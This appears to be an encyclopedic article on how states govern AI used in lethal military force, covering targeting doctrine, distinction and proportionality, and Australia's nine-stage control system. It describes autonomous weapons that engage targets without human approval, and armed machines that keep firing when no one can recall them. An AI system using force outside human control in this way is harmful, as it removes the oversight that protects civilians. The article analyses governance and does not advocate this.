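# Governing AI in the Use of Lethal Force

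## Armed force, its legal limits and the military uses of AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in most of what they do. Clerks draft documents with it, supply officers forecast demand for spare parts, analysts search drone video, and targeting staffs use it to pick out people, vehicles and buildings for attack. The governance of AI in the use of lethal force concerns only the uses that contribute to violence. It consists of the laws, orders, tests and supervision by which states try to keep force under human direction and within legal limits. "Use of force" here means armed forces' use of physical violence that may kill, injure or destroy.

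"AI" is a broad term. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) takes its definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a chatbot that answers questions about leave entitlements and software that marks a truck in a drone's video as a rocket launcher.

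The subject is armed forces in armed conflict. Police officers must meet a stricter standard under human rights law, which broadly allows lethal force only where nothing less will protect life. A soldier at war may attack an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment, even one asleep in a barracks. Human rights law still applies in war, and the Australian Department of Defence requires its personnel to follow both it and the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law). But the law of armed conflict is the main source of rules on whom and what soldiers may attack.

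### One air strike, from detection to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual for operations that combine the services, defines targeting as choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. It includes an account of a 2003 strike in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan. Five American officers wrote the original as a success story for an artillery magazine, but it still shows how many people take part in a small attack.

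A joint task force had prioritised one enemy target for a lethal strike. The officer in charge of intelligence collection assigned signals intercepts, human sources and aerial imagery to identify and follow it, and analysts confirmed the target once they found a pattern they could exploit. Meanwhile, other teams warned civilians by radio to keep out of the area, distributed posters and met local leaders. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Imagery staff then assessed the likely damage to the surroundings, as US Central Command required. The crew of an AC-130, a heavily armed aircraft, identified the target, received clearance and fired. According to the assessment afterwards, the strike killed eight of the enemy. Later that evening, a drone detected about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and the staff used the sighting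 to plan further attacks.

The writers do not say who gave the clearance. In general, the joint force commander sets the objectives and priorities. Under that commander, the commanders of the component forces nominate targets for the joint lists and approve those critical to their own operations. If a target is "sensitive", for instance because an attack is highly likely to harm civilians or cause political damage, the plan may need the approval of the President or the Secretary of Defense. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats targeting as a command function that draws on several professions. Intelligence staff analyse the enemy, operators bring combat experience, and judge advocates, who are military lawyers, advise on the law and on the rules of engagement (directives on when and against whom troops may use force). The commander, or an officer with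 delegated authority, then makes the decision, and the crew fires.

American forces carry out the last stage of such an attack in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial reference work from The Lightning Press. Finding means detecting a possible target, and fixing means establishing where and what it is. Staff then track it while others carry out the "target" step, in which they choose a weapon, check restrictions and seek approval. A crew engages the target, and analysts assess the result. In a comment attached to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy places positive identification in the fix step. A mistake in that step affects all the later ones unless somebody catches it.

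These six steps are part of a longer planning cycle, which starts with the commander's objectives, moves through target development, the choice of capabilities and the assignment of forces, and returns to planning after assessment. The U.S. Air Force calls targeting deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan or the flying schedule, and dynamic when staff identify the target too late for that. The two categories differ in how long people have to check, so a moving vehicle can be a deliberate target and a building a dynamic one.

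### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main duties of anyone who attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Wood (2025), in *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, gives the example of a person in a crowded street who draws back an arm to throw. The person could be a combatant with a grenade, who is a lawful target, or a civilian with a ball, who is not, and the two movements look much alike. A civilian who throws a grenade loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. If doubt remains about whether someone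 is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are.

Proportionality applies once the attacker has found a lawful target. Suppose the AC-130's crew had found the same eight fighters inside the village, in a house next to one where twenty villagers were asleep. The fighters would still be lawful targets, but the commander would have to call off the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage were excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for comparing the two. Software can estimate how far the blast will reach and how many people are in the next house, which helps predict the civilian harm, but a person still has to judge how much killing the eight fighters would help the campaign that night.

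The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and stop if it becomes clear that the target is wrong. The broadcasts, posters and imagery check at Sami Ghar are such precautions. AI may make more precautions feasible. Wood describes "robotic first contact", in which a commander sends a cheap, expendable machine towards people whose intentions are unclear and holds fire until they act with hostility. A commander would hesitate to expose a soldier to that risk.

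All three duties fall on people and on states. A program cannot owe a legal duty or stand trial, and the officer who relies on its output still has to comply. Under Australian Department of Defence policy, accountability cannot pass to a technology, and an identifiable official must answer for each AI capability at every stage of its life. Commanders may also be liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. There is no treaty specifically for military AI. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a note from a Dutch research centre, explains that this gap and uncertainty about how to read the existing law have led governments to draft guiding principles. In the meantime, the older duties bind states whatever tools their forces use.

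### From drafting documents to autonomous engagement

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) lists military uses of AI under seven functions, four in warfighting and three in running the organisation. Its examples can be roughly ordered by how directly the AI's output leads to an act of violence.

| Use | Example | Who acts on the output | Term |
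|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and administration | Policy chatbot, promotion records | Clerk or manager | Enterprise AI |
| Logistics | Maintenance forecasts at a depot; resupply vehicles in combat | Supply officer | Enterprise AI at the depot, operational AI in combat |
| Intelligence analysis | Object recognition in drone video | Analyst | Operational AI, decision-support system |
| Target recommendation | Ranked list of targets, estimate of collateral damage | Commander, who approves or refuses | Operational AI, decision-support system |
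| Autonomous engagement | Weapon that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Nobody, for the individual target | Autonomous weapon system |

Enterprise AI supports an organisation's administration and business functions, such as drafting, finance, personnel and software development. Forces use operational AI in military operations, and the kind that matters most here contributes to a decision to use force or carries it out. Some activities can fall into either category. Devitt and Copeland class supply vehicles in a combat zone with warfighting and those behind the lines with enterprise functions, although the vehicles might be the same. They count intelligence as part of warfighting, whereas the American AI strategy of January 2026, in a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, separates warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations.

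A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Israel's Gospel and Lavender are examples. In the opinion piece *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, writes that they combine intercepted signals, imagery and records of people's habits to propose targets for human approval. He adds that Ukraine uses AI to process more than 50,000 raw video feeds from the front each month. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran in 2026. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools helped them synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages, which are the groups of aircraft and weapons used in an attack. The 13,000 figure counts every target struck, so it is not a measure of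 how many were first suggested by AI.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The official American definition is almost the same. In practice, such a weapon differs from decision support because it attacks unless somebody stops it, whereas a recommended target is not attacked until a commander orders it. With some designs, or in some circumstances, nobody can stop the weapon once it is activated.

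The commercial language models that office workers use to write letters can also be used in military operations. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes the deployment of one on classified networks during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The essay calls this the first confirmed use of a large language model in a kinetic operation, meaning one that involves physical force. Deployment on those networks is only weak evidence that the model influenced the use of force, since a model can summarise reports during a raid without affecting any decision to shoot. Knowing which model an armed force has bought therefore reveals little about the model's role unless one also knows what staff do with its output.

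### Written rules and learned models

Autonomous weapons are older than the current wave of AI. The Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles can all engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on lethal autonomy, explains in a 2026 paper that Aegis and Patriot run on rules engineers wrote by hand. A simplified rule might be to treat an object as a missile if it approaches above a certain speed, on a certain path, and sends no friendly identification signal. A given input leads to a given output, and an engineer can trace why.

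Automated weapons that follow written rules can still kill the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down an allied Tornado jet, and the Army responded by keeping launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The change of status triggered an automatic engagement, and Patriot missiles hit friendly forces a second time. The director had either never known the rule that "ready" launchers could fire automatically or had forgotten it under pressure. The rule was part of the design, however, and investigators could identify it.

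In machine learning, a model derives its rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Engineers collect the examples, such as thousands of images in which people have marked the vehicles, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the marks. The model then generalises from the patterns in those examples to new images. Armies have a good reason to want this, as Wood explains, because nobody could write a separate instruction for every combination of behaviour and surroundings on the ground. An air-defence programmer has fewer cases to cover, because a fighter jet can do little except fly and shoot, whereas a person on the ground may run, lie down, pretend to surrender or make a gesture that only locals understand, against a background of trees, ditches and buildings.

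AI models can perform poorly on inputs unlike their training examples. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage by machine, began with training data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Americans tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine early in Russia's invasion, it was of little use, and its developers needed to add new satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing a podcast interview about the programme, concludes from this episode that a model in unfamiliar conditions will give confident wrong answers that operators cannot detect in real time. The example only partly supports this, because people did notice the problem in Ukraine, although they were tracking refugees and had more time to notice than a crew with seconds to approve a shot.

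Many trained models are predictable in the sense that they return the same answer whenever they receive exactly the same image, but nobody can list in advance the new images that will produce a wrong answer. Small changes may be enough to cause an error. For example, researchers have stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign and caused an image-recognition system to classify it as a speed-limit sign. Testers can sample the conditions they expect, but they cannot work out the model's behaviour by reading its code, whereas they can, at least in principle, with a Patriot battery.

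Some weapons combine the two methods. Harvey points out that designers may use machine learning during development to derive a weapon's classification rules or the limits within which it will fire, and then install the result as fixed code. Australian policy requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. Such a weapon might meet this requirement because an engineer could show which rule led to a shot, but the engineer could still be unable to explain why training set the threshold where it did.

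## Why AI used in armed force may need its own controls

Companies and civilian agencies have spent several years writing standards for AI. Defence ministries already apply similar rules to their own software, and could apply them more carefully to a system that ranks targets. The case for separate controls rests on seven premises: errors kill people, enemies manipulate the inputs, data are scarce and keep changing, decisions are hurried, communications fail, a distinct body of law applies, and authority runs through military command. The last two require rules that enterprise governance does not contain, and the premise about communications requires some. The other four mainly justify applying common rules more strictly.

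### What enterprise AI governance does

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify the organisation. The certificate covers the management process, so it does not show that any particular model gives correct answers.

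The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in the same year, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a defence ministry applies it to a chatbot that answers questions about leave. Under "govern", the ministry decides who is responsible for the chatbot and how much error it will accept. Under "map", staff record who will use it and what a wrong answer could cause, such as a soldier losing pay. They measure its accuracy on questions whose answers they know, and manage the remaining risk by correcting the chatbot, adding a human contact or withdrawing it. The framework lets the organisation decide how much risk to accept.

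The Pentagon's newest software rules are more specific. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took effect on 8 September and covers AI-assisted programming. Developers remain accountable for code that an AI tool writes, and must treat it as unverified input. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Staff may not enter non-public code or documents into a generative AI service unless it is approved and runs on the department's own systems. Teams also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. For each AI-enabled capability, the department's organisations must assess the risks of that particular use, set measurable benchmarks, check before deployment that the system meets them and monitor its performance afterwards.

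These rules cover all software past the prototype stage, including national security systems and software embedded in equipment. But they deal with how people build, test, secure and buy software, so a fire-control program could pass every check and still direct fire at a house full of civilians. The US Department of Defense has additional rules for weapons in a directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

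### The Australian Army Journal's case for separation

Wood's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* makes the most direct case for governing operational AI separately from enterprise AI. Wood equates operational AI with warfighting and enterprise AI with commercial applications, and argues that they differ in purpose and risk. An office language model that behaves unexpectedly is unlikely to injure anyone directly, so enterprise rules concentrate on civil liberties and on health and safety at work. Forces use operational AI where hostile people already threaten their personnel, and a failure there is likely to injure or kill soldiers or civilians. Wood also argues that armed forces plan, conduct and evaluate operations according to doctrine, so an AI system whose governance ignores doctrine may not fit into those processes.

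Wood concludes that governing both kinds of AI under the same policy frameworks is impractical, but recommends only that the Australian Department of Defence either write distinct frameworks or ensure distinct treatment within a shared one. A shared framework with stricter provisions for weapons would satisfy this recommendation. Wood's complaint that the department barely distinguished between the two kinds of AI describes the situation in late 2024, when Wood finished the research and the department was still developing policies to cover all the services.

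Wood wants additional rules for land operations within the Defence-wide rules. The sea and the air differ little from one theatre to the next, whereas an army may have to fight in jungle, desert and cities. Ground robots have trouble recognising ditches, holes and puddles and may drive into them. Armies also organise around individual soldiers, so thousands of AI systems might have to adapt to the behaviour of thousands of people. In cities, buildings block sensors and radio signals, and soldiers and their machines must make decisions more often, with civilians close by. Wood therefore asks for frameworks that account for terrain, crowded environments, unpredictable people and long deployments, and that allow training data to be updated as conditions change. The Army has had little capacity to produce land data, and would also need to decide who owns and pays for its collection.

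These differences depend more on where force is used than on which service uses it. At Sami Ghar, the crew of an AC-130 aircraft had to identify people on the ground near a village. A target-recognition model for that mission would need land data and would have to account for civilians, just as an army's would. Identification in the air can also be difficult. In 2003, a Patriot unit misidentified a Tornado and shot it down. Rules for finding targets among civilians should therefore apply to every service, while the army could keep its own rules for avoiding ditches.

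The article closes with questions for commanders at all levels to consider before they deploy a land AI system. Wood offers them as unofficial suggestions to make commanders check their assumptions and judge how far to trust the system. A commander who is unsure of an answer should consult an expert, such as the system's designer, its capability manager or a legal adviser. But Wood observes that commanders usually have to make these decisions quickly and without technical experts at hand. The questions are therefore more useful when a commander is deciding whether to take a system on an operation than once the fighting has started.

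### Harm, law and command

Wood's main premise is that errors in operational AI can kill. Faults in some civilian software can also kill, for example airline passengers or hospital patients, and regulators respond by requiring more testing and closer supervision, which are stricter versions of ordinary controls. Enterprise standards are less suited to harm that the user intends. A hospital treats any death its software causes as a failure, but an armed force wants its weapons to kill some people and spare others. It therefore can't judge whether a strike was acceptable by counting deaths, and needs a rule about who may be killed, which the law of armed conflict provides.

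An ordinary risk assessment can nevertheless catch cumulative civilian harm that this law misses. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, points out that commanders assess proportionality one strike at a time. He writes that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Even if every strike was lawful, each new target created another occasion on which some civilian deaths might count as proportionate, so the total could rise steeply. An enterprise-style assessment of the system's effects over its whole period of use would have to include that total, which is a good reason to keep such assessments for weapons as well.

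A stronger reason for separate rules is legal. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian market, but the Act does not govern what the army does with it. Enterprise standards cannot take the place of international law, which requires a commander to judge whether an attack is proportionate, because no accuracy benchmark can replace that judgement.

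Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, argues that existing law is largely adequate for AI in military operations. The legal case for separate rules therefore does not show that states need many new ones. Rosen's concern is that existing law may not cover some systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but decision-support software might escape review because it is not itself a weapon, even though it can influence which people a commander considers attacking.

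Authority also works differently in the two settings. The Department of War tells its organisations to delegate software decisions to the lowest practical level and to trust teams to move fast, with automated checks on the results. Authority to use force depends on rank and orders, and the two arrangements can conflict. If a software team retrains the model that labels vehicles in drone video, the change may affect which vehicles reach the commander's target list, although nobody on the team has any authority over targets. Enterprise rules can make the team record and test the change. Whether a commander must also approve it depends on military orders, as neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework covers this.

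### Why success in the office may not carry over to combat

Good results in an office are weak evidence of how AI will perform in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) describes today's AI as automated prediction, which uses stored information to fill in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the label on an image. To act on a prediction, people also need judgement about what they want. For example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but a person decides whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella. Companies can use AI well because stable institutions give them reliable data and fairly settled goals, but war disrupts both.

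Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that suit machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.

| Condition that suits machine learning | Lindsay's assessment of war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Rare, because a great many factors interact |
| Large digital sets of examples | Exercises supply some, but every war has unique features |
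| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are ambiguous, disputed and changing |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Most command decisions depend on such knowledge |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Commanders ask for reasons, and a court martial may do so later |
| Tolerance of error | Easier to meet, but not in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue |
| Slow change | Each side keeps adapting to the other |
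| No need for physical skill or mobility | Soldiers need both |

War comes closest to meeting the condition that errors be tolerated, because commanders expect some bombs to miss. That tolerance makes AI easier to adopt, but it is also a reason for limits imposed from outside, because civilians suffer part of the harm.

Lindsay expects AI to work best in logistics, administration, personnel and other tasks that resemble civilian work. This supports only a rough distinction between enterprise and operational AI, because Lindsay doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category and would examine each task separately. By that reasoning, a ship's gun that scans for incoming missiles over open water might suit automation better than a personnel office in the middle of a reorganisation. Lindsay also predicted that military AI would disappoint. Armed forces have since used it heavily in Gaza and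 Iran, but this does not show whether the prediction was right, since, as Sullivan notes, the performance of the Israeli systems is unknown.

Most of the data problems call for stricter use of existing rules. One is concept drift, in which conditions move away from a model's training examples while it is in use. A common remedy is to monitor benchmarks in operation, as the Department of War requires. A system that nobody can test realistically before it is needed is harder to govern. The computer scientist David Parnas raised this problem when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned defence against ballistic missiles. He argued that military software became reliable because people kept repairing it in the field, and that the armed forces even flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes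 would leave no time for repairs. A common framework can deal with such a system if officials are willing to treat the lack of realistic tests as a reason to keep it out of service.

An enemy can also cause these changes on purpose. Commercial systems face hackers and fraudsters, and the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* covers the security of AI systems from acquisition to disposal. In war, the enemy can also alter what a system's sensors detect. Wood suggests that troops might take down street signs to confuse a vehicle's navigation, alter their uniforms or paint a vehicle an unusual colour. Lindsay expects some enemies to go further and shift the fighting to places or targets, including civilians, that the AI was not trained for. Ordinary requirements for adversarial testing can cover disguises, but testers will not think of everything. When the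 enemy's tactics change, a commander has to decide whether to stop using the system, and needs another way to do its job.

Time pressure mainly affects when people must apply the controls. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, Pentagon guidance on buying language models includes a contract provision that gives suppliers 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that may break federal standards. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose mistakes staff can correct later, but if a system recommends targets, a correction three weeks later may come after the strike. Enterprise governance already includes setting a system's limits, testing it and deciding who can overrule it. For a targeting system, staff have to take these steps before an operation begins, without waiting for a complaint.

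Lost communications are harder to handle under common rules. Jamming, mountains and concrete can cut a machine off from its operator, perhaps for long periods. While the link is down, staff cannot monitor the machine's performance, update it or switch it off remotely. An ordinary safety rule could require a driverless mining truck to stop whenever it loses its signal. But an armed machine that stops may leave nearby soldiers unprotected, and one that continues may use force while nobody can call it back. Testers can check that the machine does what its designers chose, but that choice is about who authorises force and under what conditions, so it belongs in the rules on command.

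### Competition, costs and secrecy

Sullivan's case for separate governance is based more on military institutions than on the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", expect it to spread gradually because of institutional inertia, caution and regulation, but they treat the military as an exception. Sullivan tries to explain the exception by comparing incentives. A hospital waits to adopt a tool because a poor one could bring lawsuits, while an armed force worries about falling behind a rival. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and it may review funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

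Other people also suffer many of the consequences when military AI fails. Taxpayers pay for abandoned projects. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme lets foreign companies test weapons in combat, where failures can harm Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. A judge may notice that a chatbot has invented a legal citation, but after an air strike nobody may be able to establish who was in the building, and staff have reasons to report a success. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. That research predates current AI tools, so it shows how often people made such errors but not whether AI makes them more or less common.

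For these reasons, Sullivan doubts that transparency duties and voluntary commitments designed for civilian life will be enough. He wants lawyers involved when engineers design a system, stronger reviews before use, and oversight that can work under secrecy. But his argument applies to military institutions generally, not only to AI used in operations. One of his examples is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform for which he describes contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon has given advanced AI tools to millions of personnel, few of whom choose targets. If competition and secrecy weaken the usual checks, they can do so in a defence ministry's offices too, and the remedy would be stronger oversight of the whole ministry.

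Some oversight of that kind exists. The Australian Department of Defence lists parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General among the bodies that scrutinise it. An Inspector-General oversees its intelligence agencies and issued a preliminary inquiry into their use of AI in 2024. These bodies make the department less insulated than Sullivan's general description might suggest. But they cannot learn from files who was in a building if the armed force never found out.

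### Common requirements and their limits

The Australian Department of Defence applies the same three requirements to AI in warfighting and in the functions that support it, from research to decommissioning. First, its use of AI must be lawful. Second, it must follow five principles, which cover accountability, effects on people, explainability, reliability and security, and the reduction of unintended bias and harm. Third, controls must be proportionate to the likely and possible consequences. These controls include testing, training, reviews after incidents, and the Accountable Officer's written acceptance of the system's risks. For weapons, staff must also seek early legal advice on whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary.

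A payroll assistant and a target-recognition model therefore face the same basic requirements, but the target-recognition model should receive much heavier controls. This arrangement would probably satisfy the second option in Wood's recommendation. It also saves the department from writing two sets of rules on testing and record-keeping, and keeps a system under the same policy if it moves from an office to the battlefield. The weakness is that "proportionate" is imprecise. The published policy gives no threshold of expected harm above which a particular control becomes compulsory, so two officials could assess the same system differently, and a system that needs battlefield-level controls may receive only office-level ones if an official underestimates its risk.

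Osoba proposes a minimal AI governance standard for defence that adapts lessons from the private sector. Osoba argues that such standards can encourage a culture of accountability and combine technical knowledge with practised judgement. The proposal is for organisations that help decide whether a state should resort to force, so it only indirectly supports using the same standard in targeting. Named responsibilities and good records would be useful in both settings. Sullivan's objections suggest that these measures would not be enough in war, but are not a reason to abandon them.

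There is also an argument against adding either kind of control. According to Rosen, the scholar Kenneth Payne has suggested that if AI gives adversaries a decisive advantage, the most responsible course may sometimes be to regulate no further than the law already requires. Wood would answer that good governance has military value, because commanders will not use a system unless they are confident that it will help them achieve the mission. This is persuasive for controls that make a system more reliable, but less so for limits that protect civilians but put the military at some disadvantage. Those limits have to be justified by law or ethics.

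Rules limited to military operations could also miss work that contributes to a strike. Rosen cites the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding agreement that more than 50 countries had endorsed by August 2024. It calls on states to make sure their "military organizations" follow its principles. On Rosen's reading, this leaves out intelligence agencies such as the CIA and Mossad, even if they use AI to identify targets for military action. Australia's policy has a similar boundary. It covers two defence intelligence organisations, but the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects intelligence from communications, follows its own AI framework. A targeting officer could therefore rely on an intercept that a Directorate analyst had flagged using AI under different rules.

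Rosen wants the declaration to cover all defence-related uses of AI, inside and outside the military chain of command. She also argues that the stricter standards of human rights law should apply outside armed conflict, so that exceptional wartime rules do not become the default. Her approach suggests a better way to divide the rules than by separating offices from operations. Every system would have to meet common requirements, and any system that contributed to a use of force would also have to meet the additional rules on law and command, whichever agency ran it.

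States would not have to invent most of those additional rules. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) note in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that governments have long controlled military technology through measures ranging from binding law to less formal guidance. These measures vary in strength between states, which harmonise them only as far as this brings a military advantage. Australia, for example, organises its controls on force into a nine-stage system.

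## How armed forces already control the use of force

Australia presented its system of control to a UN expert group in March 2019, in the working paper *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and the expert group had led the talks since 2017, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. According to Digital Watch's report on the session, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), Australia described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every stage of a weapon's design, development and use. Many European delegations at the session instead emphasised meaningful human control, arguing that nothing else could keep autonomous weapons within the law.

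The paper also had a diplomatic purpose. In an earlier statement, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the Australian Mission in Geneva had asked for a debate better grounded in how modern armed forces exercise control, and had called a ban premature. Australia held that states needed no specific ban if they upheld existing law, a position Devitt and Copeland trace through official documents. In 2015, however, an Australian Senate committee was not convinced that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons, and recommended that Australia support an international regulatory regime. Australia's description of its controls can be accurate even if the committee was right that they are not enough.

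### From acquiring a rifle to firing it

Sanders, a legal researcher who served for decades in the Australian Army as a signals officer and legal officer, uses a soldier's rifle in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* to illustrate how armed forces control the use of force. The soldier pulls the trigger in a fraction of a second, after years of decisions by other people. The government has directed the army to acquire that particular rifle. Testers have checked that it performs as expected, and reviewers have confirmed that this performance meets legal standards in the anticipated use. The soldier has learned how to operate the rifle and what its limits are, and commanders have set controls on when and how the soldier may fire.

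Those decisions limit what the soldier can do, but the soldier still chooses whether to fire. If an enemy fighter drops his weapon and raises his hands, the soldier must hold fire, however carefully the army chose and tested the rifle. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody in the soldier's position to notice the raised hands, so the earlier controls have to cover more of the situations that a soldier would otherwise judge on the spot.

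### The nine stages

Devitt and Copeland list the nine stages in Australia's 2019 paper, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) summarises what happens in them. Devitt groups several stages and does not name everyone involved, so some of the actors and handovers below are inferred from ordinary military practice.

| Stage | Who acts | What results | What the next stage inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
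| 1. Legal and policy framework | Government and senior defence officials | Strategic direction within the law | The purposes the weapon may serve |
| 2. Design and development | Engineers and military staff | A design with intended theatres of use, safeguards and a human-machine interface | Claims about performance that testers can check |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers and legal reviewers | Test results and an Article 36 review | Known limits and any legal restrictions |
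| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The service that will use the weapon | A certified weapon and qualified personnel | A weapon ready for operations, with its limits on record |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Government and commanders | A choice of weapons for the operation | The weapons that need operating limits |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Commanders and their staff | Limits on how each weapon may operate | Limits that troops must learn and practise |
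| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Government, commanders and units | Approval to deploy and units certified for the operation | A force prepared to receive orders |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Commanders, legal advisers and operators | Rules of engagement, targeting directives and authorisations | A record of what people authorised |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Commanders and investigators | Findings about what happened | Corrections to any earlier stage |

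A weapon would normally go through the first four stages once, before it enters service, and through the others each time the force prepares for an operation. Sanders notes that the whole sequence may take decades. The last stage feeds back into all the others, so an investigator who finds that troops misread a display could send the weapon back to its designers and the troops to training.

The system depends on each restriction reaching the people who need it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which examines the American directive on autonomous weapons, explains that a legal reviewer may decide that a weapon needs special training or its own rules of engagement. Suppose the reviewer finds a weapon lawful only in open country. Instructors then have to teach that restriction, planners have to draw search areas that respect it, and commanders have to include it in their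 orders. If the restriction stays in the reviewer's file, the force may send the weapon into a town even though the review was done correctly.

### An autonomous loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the Australian Army wants one that can search for 40 minutes, uses a trained image-recognition model to find rocket launchers, and attacks without an operator's approval.

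The law in the first stage does not change, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack. The government's direction must be more detailed for the munition than for a rifle, because a soldier chooses what to fire a rifle at. Sanders argues that somebody must decide which legal rules depend too heavily on context for the munition's software to apply, and which decisions people must make in real time. The Australian Department of Defence has since published five principles for its use of AI, but they are too general for an engineer to determine from them whether the munition may attack a launcher parked beside a house.

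During design, engineers build in safeguards as they would for any weapon, but they also have to specify when the munition must abandon an attack, a decision that a rifle's designer can leave to the soldier. Devitt wants commanders to help set these limits early and to work with developers on an interface that shows how well an operator understands the situation.

Testers can measure the warhead's blast and the engine's reliability by established methods, just as they can count how many of a rifle's bullets hit a target at a given distance. They must also check how well the munition's model recognises launchers, and whether the munition breaks off its attack when something else enters the area where the warhead would cause harm. Sanders points out that test results do not settle whether the weapon is lawful, because somebody must first decide what level of performance counts as compliance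 in a particular setting. If the model mistakes one farm truck in 200 for a launcher, the force might accept that rate in an empty desert but not in a valley full of farms. Australia had not set such a standard when Sanders wrote. At acceptance, the army can certify operators in the usual way, provided their training also covers which vehicles the model misidentifies.

Pre-deployment selection changes least, because a commander who expects civilians nearby can still choose another weapon. Setting the munition's parameters takes much more work than setting a rifle's, because the parameters have to replace some of what a soldier would notice on arrival. Staff might limit the search area and duration, list the permitted types of target and require a minimum distance from buildings. According to a working paper in the CCW GGE (2019) documents, limits on task, time, area and surroundings can somewhat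 reduce unpredictability, but machine learning brings unpredictability of its own. A smaller search area gives the munition fewer chances to make a mistake, but it does not make the model better at telling trucks from launchers.

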